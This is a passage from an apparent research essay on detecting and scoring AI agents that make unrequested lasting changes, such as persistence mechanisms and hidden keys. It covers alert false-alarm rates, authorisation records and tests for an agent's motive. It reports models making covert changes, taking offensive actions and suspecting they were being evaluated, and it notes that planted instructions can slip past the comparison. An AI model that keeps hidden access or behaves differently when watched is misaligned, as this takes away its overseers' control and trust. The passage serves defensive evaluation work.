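Perfect detection would raise this share only from 16% to 17%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. Axelsson also concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. Based on studies of people who supervise industrial plants, he expected most operators to have stopped trusting a detector by the time half its alarms were false.

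A working detector can produce the 495 false alerts. If the harness flags every new persistence mechanism, and users asked for one in 5% of the harmless sessions, it will produce exactly this many. Better detection of scheduled jobs wouldn't help, because the jobs are real and the harness has to check whether someone asked for them.

Recording authorisation supplies that information. Suppose the harness compares each flagged change with the saved requests and correctly clears 90% of the false alerts, without clearing any true ones. About 50 false alerts remain beside the 95 true ones, so 66% of the alerts are now true. The result still depends heavily on how common unwanted changes are:

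| Unwanted changes per 10,000 sessions | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts after the comparison | Share of remaining alerts that are true |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 45 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | About 50 | 66% |
| 1 | About 1 | 500 | 50 | 2% |

If only one session in 10,000 contains an unwanted change, authorisation records alone aren't enough. Rarity is an even bigger problem in a search as large as Anthropic's, where a false alarm rate of 0.01% across 481 million transcripts would produce about 48,000 false alerts. A second filter could help, such as one that keeps only changes that would still take effect and that the agent didn't disclose.

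The comparison can also wrongly clear a true alert, for example by counting a planted instruction in the user's message as permission. Doing so for 10 of the 95 true alerts would raise the number of missed changes from 5 to 15. The harness should therefore keep the cleared alerts, and someone should check a random sample of them.

Requested and unwanted lasting changes are easier to tell apart in a controlled evaluation than when monitoring everyday use, because the evaluator writes the tasks. The evaluator can list in advance which lasting changes each task permits, much as TaskBound plans to do. This settles most cases before the agent starts, though the evaluator may forget to list a reasonable change that a task needs.

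### Does it matter why the agent did it?

Evaluators disagree about whether a harness should try to establish an agent's motive. Some argue that it should score only effects. An unrequested key gives the same access whether the agent created it to keep a way back or forgot to delete it. A black-box harness can't observe motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Scoring effects also lets different evaluators check the same facts.

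AgentS4D mostly takes this approach, judging a run by attempts and effects that the researchers specified beforehand. Zhou and colleagues also don't assume that an agent resisted the planted instruction on purpose just because it triggered no unsafe signal. In 1,428 runs, the agent either encountered the instruction without triggering such a signal or deliberately protected against it. Only 356 of these runs (25%) contained evidence that the agent had recognised the risk and acted on it.

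On the opposing view, motive helps predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues argue that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and proceeds anyway. By the same reasoning, an agent that forgets to delete keys might need only keys that expire automatically. An agent that hides keys from its user would need tighter permissions and independent monitoring, because it might respond to an expiry date by creating another key.

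Anthropic's account of its real-world incidents shows why the question is hard to settle. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. If that is right, a model with an ordinary office task would have little reason to act similarly. But when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

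Editing one condition and running the model again is a way to study motive without reading the model's mind. A harness could do the same for persistence:

| Possible explanation | What to change in the test | Result that would support it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The agent misunderstood the request | State plainly which lasting changes it may make | It stops making the others |
| Something it read told it to | Remove that text | It stops making the change |
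| It thought the change would help with the task | Give it a task that the change can't help with | It stops making the change |
| It tends to preserve its access whatever the task | Make all three changes | It still makes the change |

The explanation Guan and colleagues suggest belongs in the third row. They could test it by giving the agent a task that doesn't involve keeping anything running and checking whether it still creates services or schedules.

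These tests would be less reliable with a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 12 of its 20 runs in the fictional company, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It made covert changes in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

Scoring effects before motive seems the better default, because an evaluator can report that an agent left a working key without knowing why it did so. The report can then give motive as a separate, less certain finding, along with the test variations that support it.
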